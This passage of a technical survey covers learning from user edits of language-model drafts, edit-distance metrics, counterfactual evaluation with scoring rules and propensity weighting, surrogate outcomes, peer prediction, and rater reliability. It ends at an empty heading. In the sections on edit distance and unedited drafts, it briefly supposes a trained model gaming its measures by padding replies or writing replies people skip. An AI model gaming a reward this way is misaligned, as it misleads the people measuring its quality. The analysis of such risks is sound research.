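A weighted sum of features is too simple for a language model. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, therefore generalise the bound to any method that learns scores from pairs:

average regret ≤ (average ξ + average pair loss)/α

The pair loss is the difference in reward between draft and edit, positive when the current scores rank the two wrongly and negative when they rank them correctly. Since the system shows the output it scores highest, every real improvement exposes a mistake in its scores. Regret falls only if those mistakes become smaller or rarer. For weighted sums, this reproduces the earlier bound. Tucker and colleagues don't expect a similar formula for deep networks, so the theorem shows what training should minimise but doesn't guarantee that training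 will succeed.

In the algorithm, the language model writes one or more candidates and shows the user the one whose probability has risen most relative to the starting model. The user edits this draft, and the model learns from the edit through direct preference optimization (DPO). In the experiments, a second language model, trained beforehand on each task's preference data, took the user's place. In one version, this second model rewrote only the last few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a draft. In another, it wrote five replies of its own, and the program returned the weakest one that was still better than the draft. Rewards rose during training in both versions, even when the second model changed only the last five tokens of a summary.

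The researchers also trained models on error-free comparisons between two of the learner's own outputs. GPT-4 preferred the models trained on the expert's fresh replies to their starting models 67% of the time on summaries and 59% on helpful-assistant replies. For the models trained on comparisons, the rates were 56% and 54%.

These win rates are weak evidence for edits, because the expert wrote whole new replies instead of editing the draft. The expert's replies also exposed the learner to text from a model already trained for the task, whereas the comparisons covered only the learner's own attempts. Tucker and colleagues caution against comparing the two formats directly, since only comparisons need a separate labelling task.

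In a further test, the program returned the expert's best reply even when it was worse than the draft. Late in training, more than 35% of the preferences on summaries and more than 45% on assistant replies favored the worse text, yet the win rates hardly changed. However, the program chose the best of five candidates, which kept each error as small as those candidates allowed. A real editor's errors may do far more damage, for example when an employee replaces a correct deadline with a false one.

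### Repeated editing and the balance equation

Tucker and colleagues use an edit only as a preference. Misra and colleagues also analyse the edited text as an example to imitate (SFT) and the edit distance as a quantity to minimise (reinforcement learning). Their ideal model, p*, best balances a low expected edit distance against staying close to the starting model.

To connect users' behaviour with this ideal, they assume a balance equation. Write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user who receives draft y for prompt x turns it into y′. For every pair of outputs,

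q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = p*(y′ | x) / p*(y | x)

If the ideal model would write a short reply four times as often as a long one, users must shorten long replies at four times the rate they lengthen short ones. Misra and colleagues show that edits that meet this condition follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower edit cost in place of higher reward. This justifies using DPO on edits.

They also assume that a single edit turns any draft into the best output with a probability of at least γ. Together, the assumptions imply a contraction:

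D(edited texts, p*) ≤ (1 − γ) D(drafts, p*)

D is the total variation distance, the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the refund model can write only a long reply or a short one, and the ideal mix is 80% short. Staff shorten 40% of long drafts and lengthen 10% of short ones, which satisfies the balance equation. They end up with a short reply after 40% of long drafts and 90% of short ones, so γ is 0.4. If 20% of the model's drafts are short and colleagues keep editing one another's versions, the mix changes as follows:

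| Stage | Short replies | Distance from ideal | Limit set by the contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 20% | 0.60 | – |
| After one edit | 50% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| After two edits | 65% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| After three edits | 72.5% | 0.075 | 0.13 |

In practice, one person edits each draft once, so a model that imitates the edits learns the 50% mix. To get closer to the ideal, the shop must deploy the new model, collect edits of its drafts and train again. Misra and colleagues prove that with enough edits in each round, the average regret falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as in coactive learning.

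The balance equation is a strong assumption. The ideal model gives some probability to every reply that the starting model can write, so if users ever change y into y′, the equation implies that they also sometimes change y′ into y. It is plausible that users shorten some replies and lengthen others, but hardly plausible that they would add the false promise in draft A to a reply that lacked it. In the paper's one worked example, the user jumps to the best output with a fixed probability and otherwise picks any output at random, whereas real edits usually stay close to the draft.

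### What limits each method

The three theorems give upper limits on how far each method can fall short of the ideal. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they come to this:

| Method | What governs the error | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | How close one edit comes to the ideal | 1/√n + (1 − γ)D₀ |
| DPO | How well the recorded pairs cover what the trained model will write | C/√n |
| Reinforcement learning | How simple the cost function is, and how often the starting model writes ideal replies | K√(d/n) |

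For SFT, D₀ is the distance between the starting model and the ideal, which is 0.6 in the example. More edits shrink only the 1/√n term, so the gap left by partial repairs remains.

The limit for DPO has no such remainder. C bounds how much worse a model can be at judging pairs that contain its own new outputs than at judging pairs like those in the data. If C is 10 instead of 1, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many edits. The omitted constant can also be very large, because it grows roughly exponentially with the highest possible edit cost.

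For reinforcement learning, d is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of drafts whose costs the system needs data on before it can predict the rest. It is low if cost depends on a few features in a simple way. K measures how rare the ideal replies are among the starting model's drafts. K is 1.8 in the example. If only 1% of the drafts were short, K would be 8, and the same accuracy would take about 20 times as many edits. This theorem doesn't need the balance equation, but it does need an algorithm that assigns each draft the highest cost consistent with the data, which Misra and colleagues call impractical to compute in general.

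### Tests with simulated editors

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) simulated two writing tasks, summarising documents and composing emails from notes. GPT-4 acted as the editor and had a hidden preference for each type of document, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages. It first checked whether a draft met the preference and edited the draft only if it didn't. Without this check, GPT-4 edited every draft. The penalty for a draft was the edit distance, in tokens, between it and the edited version.

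Gao and colleagues left the writing model's parameters unchanged. Their method has the model describe the preference behind each edit, stores the description, and adds descriptions from similar documents to later prompts. Over 200 documents, the best versions of the method reduced the total edit distance from 48,269 to 32,974 on summaries and from 31,103 to 8,391 on emails. Applying a single description, inferred from the first five edits, to every later summary raised the total for summaries to 65,218. An edit doesn't show which documents the reason for it applies to, so a preference learned from one kind of document can make the model's writing worse on another.

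Misra and colleagues used the same tasks to compare training methods. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3, a larger open model, simulated two users who edited them. The thorough editor enforced every hidden preference for a document, while the partial editor enforced a random selection. The researchers collected 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each editor. All trained models then wrote 200 test outputs for the thorough editor. The figures below are edit distances divided by draft length, averaged over three runs. This ratio can exceed 1 because users may insert more text than the draft contained.

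| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Joint SFT and DPO loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Switching between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

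The worst-case gap is the most a method fell behind the best one in any of the four settings. The joint method adds the two losses. The switching method keeps the SFT, DPO and joint models, and for each prompt picks the one with the lowest average edit cost so far, after adjusting the averages in favor of models it has rarely tried. The published worst-case gaps for the joint and switching methods are nearly equal, but the mean costs in the table would give gaps of about 0.15 for the joint method and 0.08 for switching.

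The SFT results fit the theory. Training on thorough edits of summaries nearly halved the cost, while training on partial edits barely changed it. DPO did equally well on emails with either editor, but on summaries it did worse with thorough edits than with partial edits or no training, which doesn't fit the theory. The DPO and joint models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut off such repetition before scoring. Some of DPO's cost may therefore come from unstable training rather than a lack of information in the preferences.

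DPO's lead over SFT on partially edited summaries is also uncertain, because the SFT result varied widely between runs. When a different language model did the editing at test time, SFT scored 0.77 and DPO 0.78. DPO kept its lead on emails, and on summaries both combined methods still did better than SFT or DPO alone.

All the editors in this comparison were language models, and Misra and colleagues leave a study with human editors to future work. They didn't test the reinforcement learning method, because it was too hard to implement. The experiments therefore used edit distance to measure success and to choose between models, but not as a training reward.

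### Edit distance as a measure of quality

Suppose a draft offers a refund of £19 for a £49 kettle and opens with "Dear customer, thank you for contacting us today". An employee corrects the amount and changes the opening to "Hi Maria, sorry about your kettle". Counted in words, the first edit has a size of 1 and the second has a size of 8. A model that could learn only one of these corrections would reduce the total size of the edits more by learning the greeting, although the wrong amount does more harm. The word count is also an unreliable measure of effort, since finding a wrong digit can take longer than retyping a greeting.

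Misra and colleagues' theorems don't correct this, because they define the ideal model by edit cost. In coactive learning, α is defined in terms of the user's own reward, so correcting the amount could count as a large improvement, but the learner has no information about its size. DPO ignores edit distance and treats the whole edit as one preference. It therefore doesn't rank the greeting above the amount because of length, but it also has no signal that the amount matters more.

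A developer could use a different distance, since the theorems allow any measure that has an upper limit and is zero for an unchanged text. For example, changing an amount or date could add 50 to the distance, and changing any other word could add 1. Someone would have to choose these weights, because the edit doesn't show how serious each error was. A weighted measure could also add less for moved text. Moving a 12-word sentence can add 24 to the ordinary edit distance, which counts 12 deletions and 12 insertions.

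Gao and colleagues note that a few very long edits can dominate the total edit distance, so they also report the distance divided by the length of the draft or the edited text, whichever is longer. Correcting one wrong amount then gives a distance of 0.05 in a 20-word reply but 0.01 in a 100-word reply. A model trained on this measure could therefore lower its score by adding harmless sentences that nobody bothers to delete.

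### Outputs that nobody edits

An employee may leave a draft unedited because they approved it, overlooked an error or never read it. Suppose 60% of drafts are good, and employees read 70% of all drafts and correct every faulty one they read. They leave 72% of drafts unedited, and one in six of those is faulty. SFT would train a model to imitate these faulty drafts, and a method that scores drafts by how little they were edited would give them the best possible score.

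If people skip drafts at random, the model learns more slowly but in the same direction. If staff in the earlier example had read only half of the replies of each length, they would have shortened 20% of the long ones and lengthened 5% of the short ones. The ratio is still four to one, so repeated editing leads to the same mix, but each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to it instead of half.

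The direction changes when the chance that staff read a draft depends on the draft itself. If staff read 90% of short replies but only 40% of long ones, they shorten 16% of the long replies and lengthen 9% of the short ones. With repeated editing, the share of short replies settles at 64%, although it would reach 80% if the same staff read everything. Reinforcement learning that penalizes edits would make this worse, since a model could earn a high reward by writing replies that people are unlikely to read closely.

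The studies treat unedited outputs differently. Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that a learner can easily detect unchanged results and drop them. Tucker and colleagues made no update when the expert couldn't improve a draft, except in their noise tests. Gao and colleagues' method treats little or no editing as confirmation that it inferred the user's preference correctly, and stores that preference for later use. This works in their simulation because the editor checks every draft, but if a user left a draft unedited because they hadn't read it, the method would store the inferred preference even if it was wrong.

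In a small test by Gao and colleagues, three people reviewed 20 summaries and were told to edit only those that didn't fit a stated preference. They left unchanged 60% of the method's summaries and 77% of those written by a model that had received the true preference. They were asked to review every text, but in ordinary use people may leave a draft unchanged because they haven't read it. A product could record whether someone opened a draft and how long it stayed on the screen, which would identify some unread drafts but not errors the reader missed.

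## Checking feedback when only one output is used

A customer complains that her new toaster arrived with a scratch. Reply A offers her a £10 discount if she keeps it, and reply B offers an exchange. An employee says A is better, the shop sends A, and the customer doesn't write again. Perhaps B would also have worked, or left her happier, but the shop can't find out because it can't go back and send her B instead.

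### Why a choice is harder to check than a forecast

The employee's choice between the two replies is a claim about how their results would differ, but the shop sees only the result of the reply it sends. A forecast that reply A, the one sent, has a 70% chance of resolving the complaint concerns only that reply. A single case can't show whether 70% was right, but if about 70 of every 100 complaints with that forecast are resolved, the employee's 70% forecasts are well calibrated. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) makes a similar distinction between observational correctness, which concerns actions whose results can be observed, and counterfactual correctness, which concerns actions whose results can't.

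Collecting more choices doesn't solve the problem. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, gives an example that fits the shop. An employee picks the reply to send, and a colleague recommends one. A cautious reply is always worth 2. A bold reply is worth 3 if it works and 1 if it fails, so it is the better choice when its chance of working is above 50%. Three situations occur equally often:

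| Employee sends | Colleague recommends | Chance that the bold reply works, if the colleague knows more | Chance that the bold reply works, if the employee knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0% | 40% |
| Cautious | Bold | 80% | 40% |
| Bold | Bold | 80% | 80% |

The two people disagree only in the middle row. If the colleague knows more, the shop should have followed the recommendation, and if the employee knows more, the shop was right to ignore it. But the shop sends the bold reply only in the last row, where it works 80% of the time whoever knows more, so the records are the same in both cases, however long the shop keeps them.

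Babichenko also considers the case where both people know about the test and care only about winning it. If they choose at the same time, a test can identify the better-informed person, but it distorts the decisions. In Babichenko's test with two replies, the employee gains the value of the reply sent if the colleague recommended the same one, and loses that value otherwise. If everyone knows that one reply is worth 9 and the other 1, the employee does best by sending the better reply only 10% of the time. With two options, no test that averages a score over cases can both identify the better-informed person and guarantee more than half the value of the best decisions, and a coin toss already achieves half. If one person sees the other's choice first, no such test works in general.

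The difficulty disappears if both people also predict the result of the reply the shop sends. The person whose predictions have the smaller average squared error knows more.

### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a rater gives A a 0.7 chance of resolving the complaint and B a 0.4 chance. The shop sends A, which resolves it, so the forecast for A scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If the customer had complained again, that forecast would have scored 0.49. The forecast for B can't be scored because the shop didn't send B.

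The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so raters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. If a rater believes that the chance is q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The rater's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q. If q is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9.

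This gives the rater a reason to be honest about A but not about B. Suppose she believes that A has a 0.3 chance of a good result and B a 0.7 chance, but she wants the shop to send A because exchanges make more work for her. The shop sends whichever reply has the higher forecast. If she is honest, it sends B, and her expected score is 0.21. If she states 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, it sends A, and her expected score is still 0.21, but the customer's chance of a good result falls from 70% to 30%.

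The score can give a rater a reason to lie. Suppose she believes that reply A has a 0.1 chance of success and reply B a 0.6 chance. Lower scores are better, and she expects 0.09 if the shop sends A but 0.24 if it sends B, because A's almost certain failure is easier to forecast. If she states 0.1 for A but only 0.05 for B, the shop sends A, the worse reply, and her expected score improves.

Researchers first analysed this problem in decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each possible action and a decision maker then picks one. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%, and earns money by making the market more accurate. If she corrects the figure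 for A, the manager still hires B and cancels all bets on A, so she earns nothing. If she also lowers the figure for B to below 70%, the manager hires A and pays her for correcting A's figure.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can reliably reward honest forecasts in such a market if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the proof to any decision rule that can leave some action with no chance of selection. A shop with a single adviser can ask only for a recommendation, a simpler option that Chen, Kash and colleagues also analyse in a 2014 article. If the shop pays a bonus whenever the reply it sends resolves the complaint, an adviser with no other stake gains by recommending the better reply, but has no reason to say accurately how good the other one is.

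### Sending the other reply at random

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every action some chance of selection and to divide each score by that chance. Suppose the shop sends the reply with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other reply 10% of the time. When it sends the other reply, it multiplies the score by ten. The expected contribution of that forecast is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 times its ordinary expected Brier score, just as if the shop had seen both results. A rater who states 0.2 for B while believing 0.7 now adds 0.25 to her expected score. Without the multiplication, she would add only 0.025.

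A rater who cares only about the score then does best by reporting honestly. Chen and colleagues leave out other motives, and a rater who has one loses little by lying slightly. If she believes that A has a 0.7 chance and B a 0.8 chance, she can reverse their order by stating 0.76 and 0.74, which worsens her expected score by only about 0.007. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) therefore considers payments that offset what an expert stands to gain from the decision, but the decision maker has to know roughly how large that gain is.

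Choosing which output to use at random gives the shop fewer good results and makes the scores noisier. In the table, we assume that A resolves 70% of complaints and B 40%, and that the rater knows these rates and reports them.

| Chance of sending B | Resolved per 1,000 complaints | Scored forecasts for B | Weight on each | Standard deviation of B's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 500 | 2 | 0.28 |
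| 10% | 670 | 100 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 697 | 10 | 100 | 2.58 |

B's average score is 0.24 in every row. If the shop could see B's result every time, the standard deviation would be about 0.10. With a 10% chance of using B, the shop needs 64 times as many complaints to measure B's average score as precisely. As the chance of choosing an action approaches zero, the amount the decision maker might have to pay grows without limit.

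*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of a proxy outcome to avoid deliberately taking inferior actions. The shop could ask what share of a customer panel would accept reply B, and then show B to the panel, whichever reply it sends to the customer. But panel members don't have to keep the scratched toaster, so their answers may differ from those of a customer who does. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists this approach alongside random choice, compensation payments and zero-sum scores for competing forecasters.

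A shop should also randomise only between drafts that someone has already judged acceptable, such as the discount and the exchange. It shouldn't send 10% of customers the false two-day promise from the refund example just to score a forecast.

Even then, a trial reveals only averages. If A resolves 70% of complaints and B resolves 40%, A could work where B wouldn't for anywhere from 30 to 60 of every hundred customers. No trial, however large, can narrow this range, so it can't confirm that A was better for the woman with the toaster.

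### Learning from logged replies

The same weighting can estimate how a different rule for choosing replies would have performed. In inverse propensity weighting, a reply's propensity is the probability with which the old rule sent it. The estimate for the new rule is

(1/n) × sum of rᵢ π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the result in case i, μ is the propensity, and π is the probability that the new rule would have sent the same reply.

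Suppose half of 1,000 complaints come from angry customers, and the shop sends B to 18% of the angry customers and 2% of the calm ones. B resolves 27 of the 90 angry complaints and 7 of the 10 calm ones, or 34% in total. This understates how well B would do across all customers, because most of its recipients were angry. Always sending B would resolve an estimated (27/0.18 + 7/0.02)/1,000 = 50%. The calculation needs the correct propensities, here 18% and 2%, and it fails if the shop never sends B to calm customers, because there are then no outcomes from that group to weight.

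According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), Netflix keeps a small share of its traffic for random exploration and records the exact probability with which it chose each image or clip it shows. It can then compare new models with the current one without a separate live test of each.

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that production language systems usually showed the most likely output instead of sampling one at random, so users rated only that output. These ratings still give some information about alternatives, because different outputs share words and a model can learn where particular words do well. But if ratings run from 0 to 1, simple training on these logs raises the probability of every output that scored above 0, including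 poor ones. Subtracting the average rating makes training lower the probability of outputs that scored below average.

A doubly robust estimate uses a model to predict the result of every reply, then corrects those predictions with the weighted records. If the model predicts that B would resolve 60% of complaints, but B resolves 40% when the shop sends it at random, the correction is −20 percentage points. If the predictions are nearly right for each customer, the weights multiply only small errors, so the estimate is less noisy. If the shop doesn't send replies at random, the records can't correct the predictions for unused replies. Kreutzer and colleagues nevertheless cite simulations in which even an imperfect model greatly narrowed the gap between learning from logs and learning from live feedback.

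Weighting works badly when each possible text counts as a separate action. If a new model gives every token of a 200-token reply a probability only 5% higher than the old model did, the weight on that reply is about 17,000. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested such weights on 4,961 chatbot prompts and five systems. Even with stabilised weights, the estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time. Generating new replies and scoring them with a calibrated language-model judge ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method predicts human judgments.

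It is more practical to randomise among a few options and record which one the system used. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates choices of tool and style this way, although it had to estimate the probability of each choice afterwards. It also corrects for missing ratings, since a model could partly predict which turns users would rate. If satisfied customers are more likely to leave a rating, the average rating is too high even when the shop picks its replies at random.

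Estimates from logs may still fail to show which of two similar systems is better. *Beyond IPS* (2026) compares estimates from logs with live results for six versions of an advertising system. The top two versions' estimates differed by only 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 of 50 random subsamples. The paper recommends live tests for such cases.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The shop may care more about whether the customer still buys from it a year later than about whether she complains again within two weeks. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how early measures can stand in for a late outcome. A developer first uses old records to learn how to predict the late outcome from the early measures, then runs a short experiment and compares the average prediction in each group.

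Suppose that in the old records, 50% of customers who didn't complain again ordered something within a year, compared with 30% of those who did. In an experiment, a new style of reply raises the share who don't complain again from 60% to 70%. The predicted increase in the share of customers who order within a year is 0.10 × (50 − 30) = 2 percentage points.

The shop must assign the styles at random, or in a way it can adjust for. The method also needs two further assumptions:

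- **Surrogacy:** once the early measures are known, the choice of reply gives no further information about the late outcome.
- **Comparability:** early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in the old records and in the experiment.

The false promise in the refund example shows how surrogacy can fail. Suppose the early measure is a satisfaction score taken on the day of the reply. Customers like being promised their money within two days, and in the old records satisfied customers stayed loyal, so the index predicts that the promise will increase loyalty. But the money hasn't arrived by day three, which reduces later orders without affecting the first day's score. Counting complaints over two weeks would capture more of the harm.

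An early measure can also mislead when something else affects both it and the late outcome. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of free time, which increases both how much people watch a streaming service now and how likely they are to keep their subscription. An index that ignores free time overstates the benefit of getting people to watch more. In extreme cases, a change raises early viewing among loyal subscribers but drives away others who were close to leaving, so viewing rises while retention falls.

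The developer can't test surrogacy with these two datasets, because neither contains both the reply and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues tested it with a Californian job-training experiment that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the late outcomes at one site and predicted them using data from three others. With six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records, their estimate came close to the measured nine-year effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

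Experience at online companies is more mixed. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarise a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, who said that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. In 200 Netflix tests, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that running more, shorter tests can be worth the occasional error.

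The exceptions matter for AI replies because content quality is one of them. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. The group was more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts also warned that an early measure can stop predicting the later outcome once a company tries to improve that measure. For example, activity after seven days may predict activity after 60 days until the company starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Similarly, a shop that trains its model to prevent second complaints might get replies that make it hard to complain again.

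Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether an early measure works. Landesberg and Narayan apply this kind of check to AI judges, treating a cheap judge's score as the early measure and an expensive label as the outcome. For each new system, they collect a small sample of expensive labels and test whether the average prediction error is zero. The calibration based on the original system passed this test for three other systems but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31. Even when the average error is zero, predictions can be too high for some groups of customers and too low for others.

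### Judgments with no observable outcome

No later event shows whether an apology sounded sincere, so a developer can test judgments like this only against other judgments or cases prepared in advance.

Asking a person to rate the same draft again some weeks later shows whether their ratings are consistent. Kreutzer and colleagues report that removing raters who contradicted themselves made absolute ratings more reliable. But an employee who believes a draft's false promise of a two-day payment will praise it both times, so repeat ratings won't reveal the error.

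Hidden test items are drafts with a known fault, such as a wrong amount, mixed in with ordinary work. They measure correctness, but only for faults that someone thought to plant. A test needs many of them, because a rater who catches 80% of such faults will usually score between about 60% and 100% on a test of 20.

A panel of experts can reduce the effect of individual slips. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all three learned the same outdated refund rule, their majority is no better than one expert on questions about that rule. Agreement doesn't show whether experts are right or share a mistake. On yes-or-no questions, two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree in only 68% of cases, while two raters with the same false belief give the same wrong answer whenever that belief decides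 the question.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) evaluates and trains language models with peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps a predictor guess someone else's. Suppose the predictor gives a 50% chance that Ben will find a draft rude, and raises it to 80% after seeing that Anna did. If Ben agrees, Anna scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and if he doesn't, she scores −0.92. If the 80% is accurate and Ben is honest, her honest answer scores 0.19 on average, while the opposite answer would score −0.64.

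If Ben isn't honest, Anna may do better by misreporting the same way. When all raters swap the labels "rude" and "polite", their answers predict one another as well as before. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) notes that a payment rule can't detect the swap without outside knowledge of how common each label should be. Raters could also agree to call every long draft rude. If half the drafts are long and the predictor has learned the pattern, each answer earns log(1/0.5) = 0.69, more than three times the honest average.

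*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game that displayed the possible earnings. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, and workers with no incentive to tell the truth were more honest. Real rating tasks are more complicated, so coordination may be harder. Another weakness is that the usual guarantees concern only average scores, as Zhang, Pennock and Xu point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025). If a company pays a bonus only to its top 10% of raters, a strategy with a lower but more variable score may pay better than honesty.

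The Bayesian truth serum asks raters for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of employees say the two-day promise is wrong, while the group predicted that only 15% would. That answer earns log(30/15) = 0.69, and the majority answer, with 70% against a predicted 85%, earns −0.19. Employees who know the refund rule also know that many colleagues don't, so the method can reward an informed minority.

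But a false rumour that refunds now take 30 days could produce the same percentages, if the raters who believe it know that few others have heard it. Under assumptions about what raters expect of one another, Prelec's method guarantees that honest answers earn the most on average, but not that they are true.

### Checking edits and critiques

A colleague can check the facts in an edit, critique or marked span against the shop's refund rules without waiting for an outcome or knowing what would have happened with the unused draft.

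A critic who names a real fault may still have missed others, including the most serious one. To check for this, a developer can plant faults in some drafts and count how many the critic reports. The test should also include sound drafts, because a critic who objects to everything would find every planted fault.

A developer can check whether an edit improves the whole reply by showing judges the draft and the edited version in random order, without saying which is which. If 60 of 100 judgments favour the edits, the true rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. But this check can miss mistakes that neither the editor nor the judges know enough to notice.

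A randomised trial can test how edits affect customers. After an employee edits a draft, a program randomly selects the draft or the edit, with equal probability, for the shop to send. Comparing edited replies with unedited ones would be misleading, because employees may edit most heavily when a complaint is difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in resolved complaints from 60% to 70%, the trial needs about 350 replies in each group. To detect an increase from 60% to 62%, it needs about 9,300 in each group. The trial measures the average effect of the edits, so a few harmful ones can go unnoticed among many useful ones. The shop should exclude drafts with serious errors, so the trial mostly tests edits to style and completeness.

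A trial can test critiques in the same way, by comparing the original draft with a revision that follows the critique. A poor result may mean that the critique was wrong or that the revision was badly written.

| Format | Checks when the shop uses one output | Further checks with random use | Checks without an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | None for the claim that one output is better | Whether preferred outputs do better on average | Repeat choices, hidden pairs with a known answer, peer prediction |
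| Absolute rating | Whether highly rated outputs do better than low-rated ones, among those used | Whether choosing outputs by rating improves results | Repeat ratings, hidden test items, expert panels |
| Critique | Whether the named fault exists | Whether revisions that follow the critique do better | Planted faults, sound drafts as controls |
| Marked span | Whether the marked words are wrong | Whether replacing the words improves results | Planted faults, comparison with experts' marks |
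| Edit | Whether changed facts are correct | Whether edits do better than the original drafts | Blind judges |
| Outcome prediction | Brier score for the output used, directly or later | Scores for forecasts about the other outputs | Repeat forecasts, which test only consistency |
| Hindsight rating | Whether the result shown to the rater really happened | Whether the output caused the result | Repeat ratings, expert panels |

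## Experiments comparing ratings with pairwise choices

In theory, the better format is whichever is less noisy for the people and outputs in question. To measure the noise, researchers have to collect both ratings and comparisons of the same outputs. Few have done so, and their results disagree.

### How consistently people rate and compare

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) ran an early direct comparison of ratings and pairwise choices on machine translation. They suspected that an earlier attempt to learn from shoppers' star ratings had failed because the ratings were too unreliable. They prepared 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. The translations in each pair had similar lengths but differed in quality according to an automatic measure. Sixteen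 university students scored the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 compared the pairs, with "no preference" as a third option. The researchers showed a quarter of the material twice to check whether people would repeat their own answers.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, all data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, each person's scale standardised | 0.28 | – |
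| Same person, second time (average) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between people, most self-consistent only | 0.51 (8 of 16 people) | 0.39 (5 of 14 people) |
| Between people, most disputed items removed | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Standardising subtracts each person's average score from their scores and divides by the spread of those scores, which removes differences like the one between Anna and Ben. Comparisons don't need standardising because they have no scale to correct. The last two rows for ratings also use standardised scores.

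People repeated their own choices more reliably than their own scores, but with so few participants the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The row for self-consistent people is also weak evidence, because the researchers picked a separate cut-off for each format, and these cut-offs kept half of the people who gave ratings but only about a third of those who made pairwise choices.

The two kinds of filtering suggest different sources of disagreement. Several raters were erratic, so agreement rose quickly once the researchers dropped them. The people who compared pairs were more consistent, and more of their disagreement came from difficult pairs, such as two translations with different errors. A student who always puts fluency first will make the same choice when shown such a pair twice, but will still disagree with a student who puts accuracy first.

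People who compared translations scored the ease of their task at 5.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, and people who rated translations scored theirs at 4.8. Raters found it hard to weigh different types of error against each other, and to score a long sentence with a few serious mistakes. People making comparisons had trouble with translations that were similar or similarly bad.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected ratings and pairwise choices from the same people on a larger scale. Paid annotators scored each of two chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then picked one of six options, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. Most pairs had three to five annotators.

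Agreement on the raw choices was 0.49, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The team then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and removed pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.84. Removing pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.88. Helpfulness ratings, also without outliers, had reached 0.79. But dropping answers that disagree is bound to increase agreement, and the comparisons went through an extra round of filtering. The raw 0.49 is a better guide to what a developer can expect from a new group of annotators.

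### How often the two formats pick the same winner

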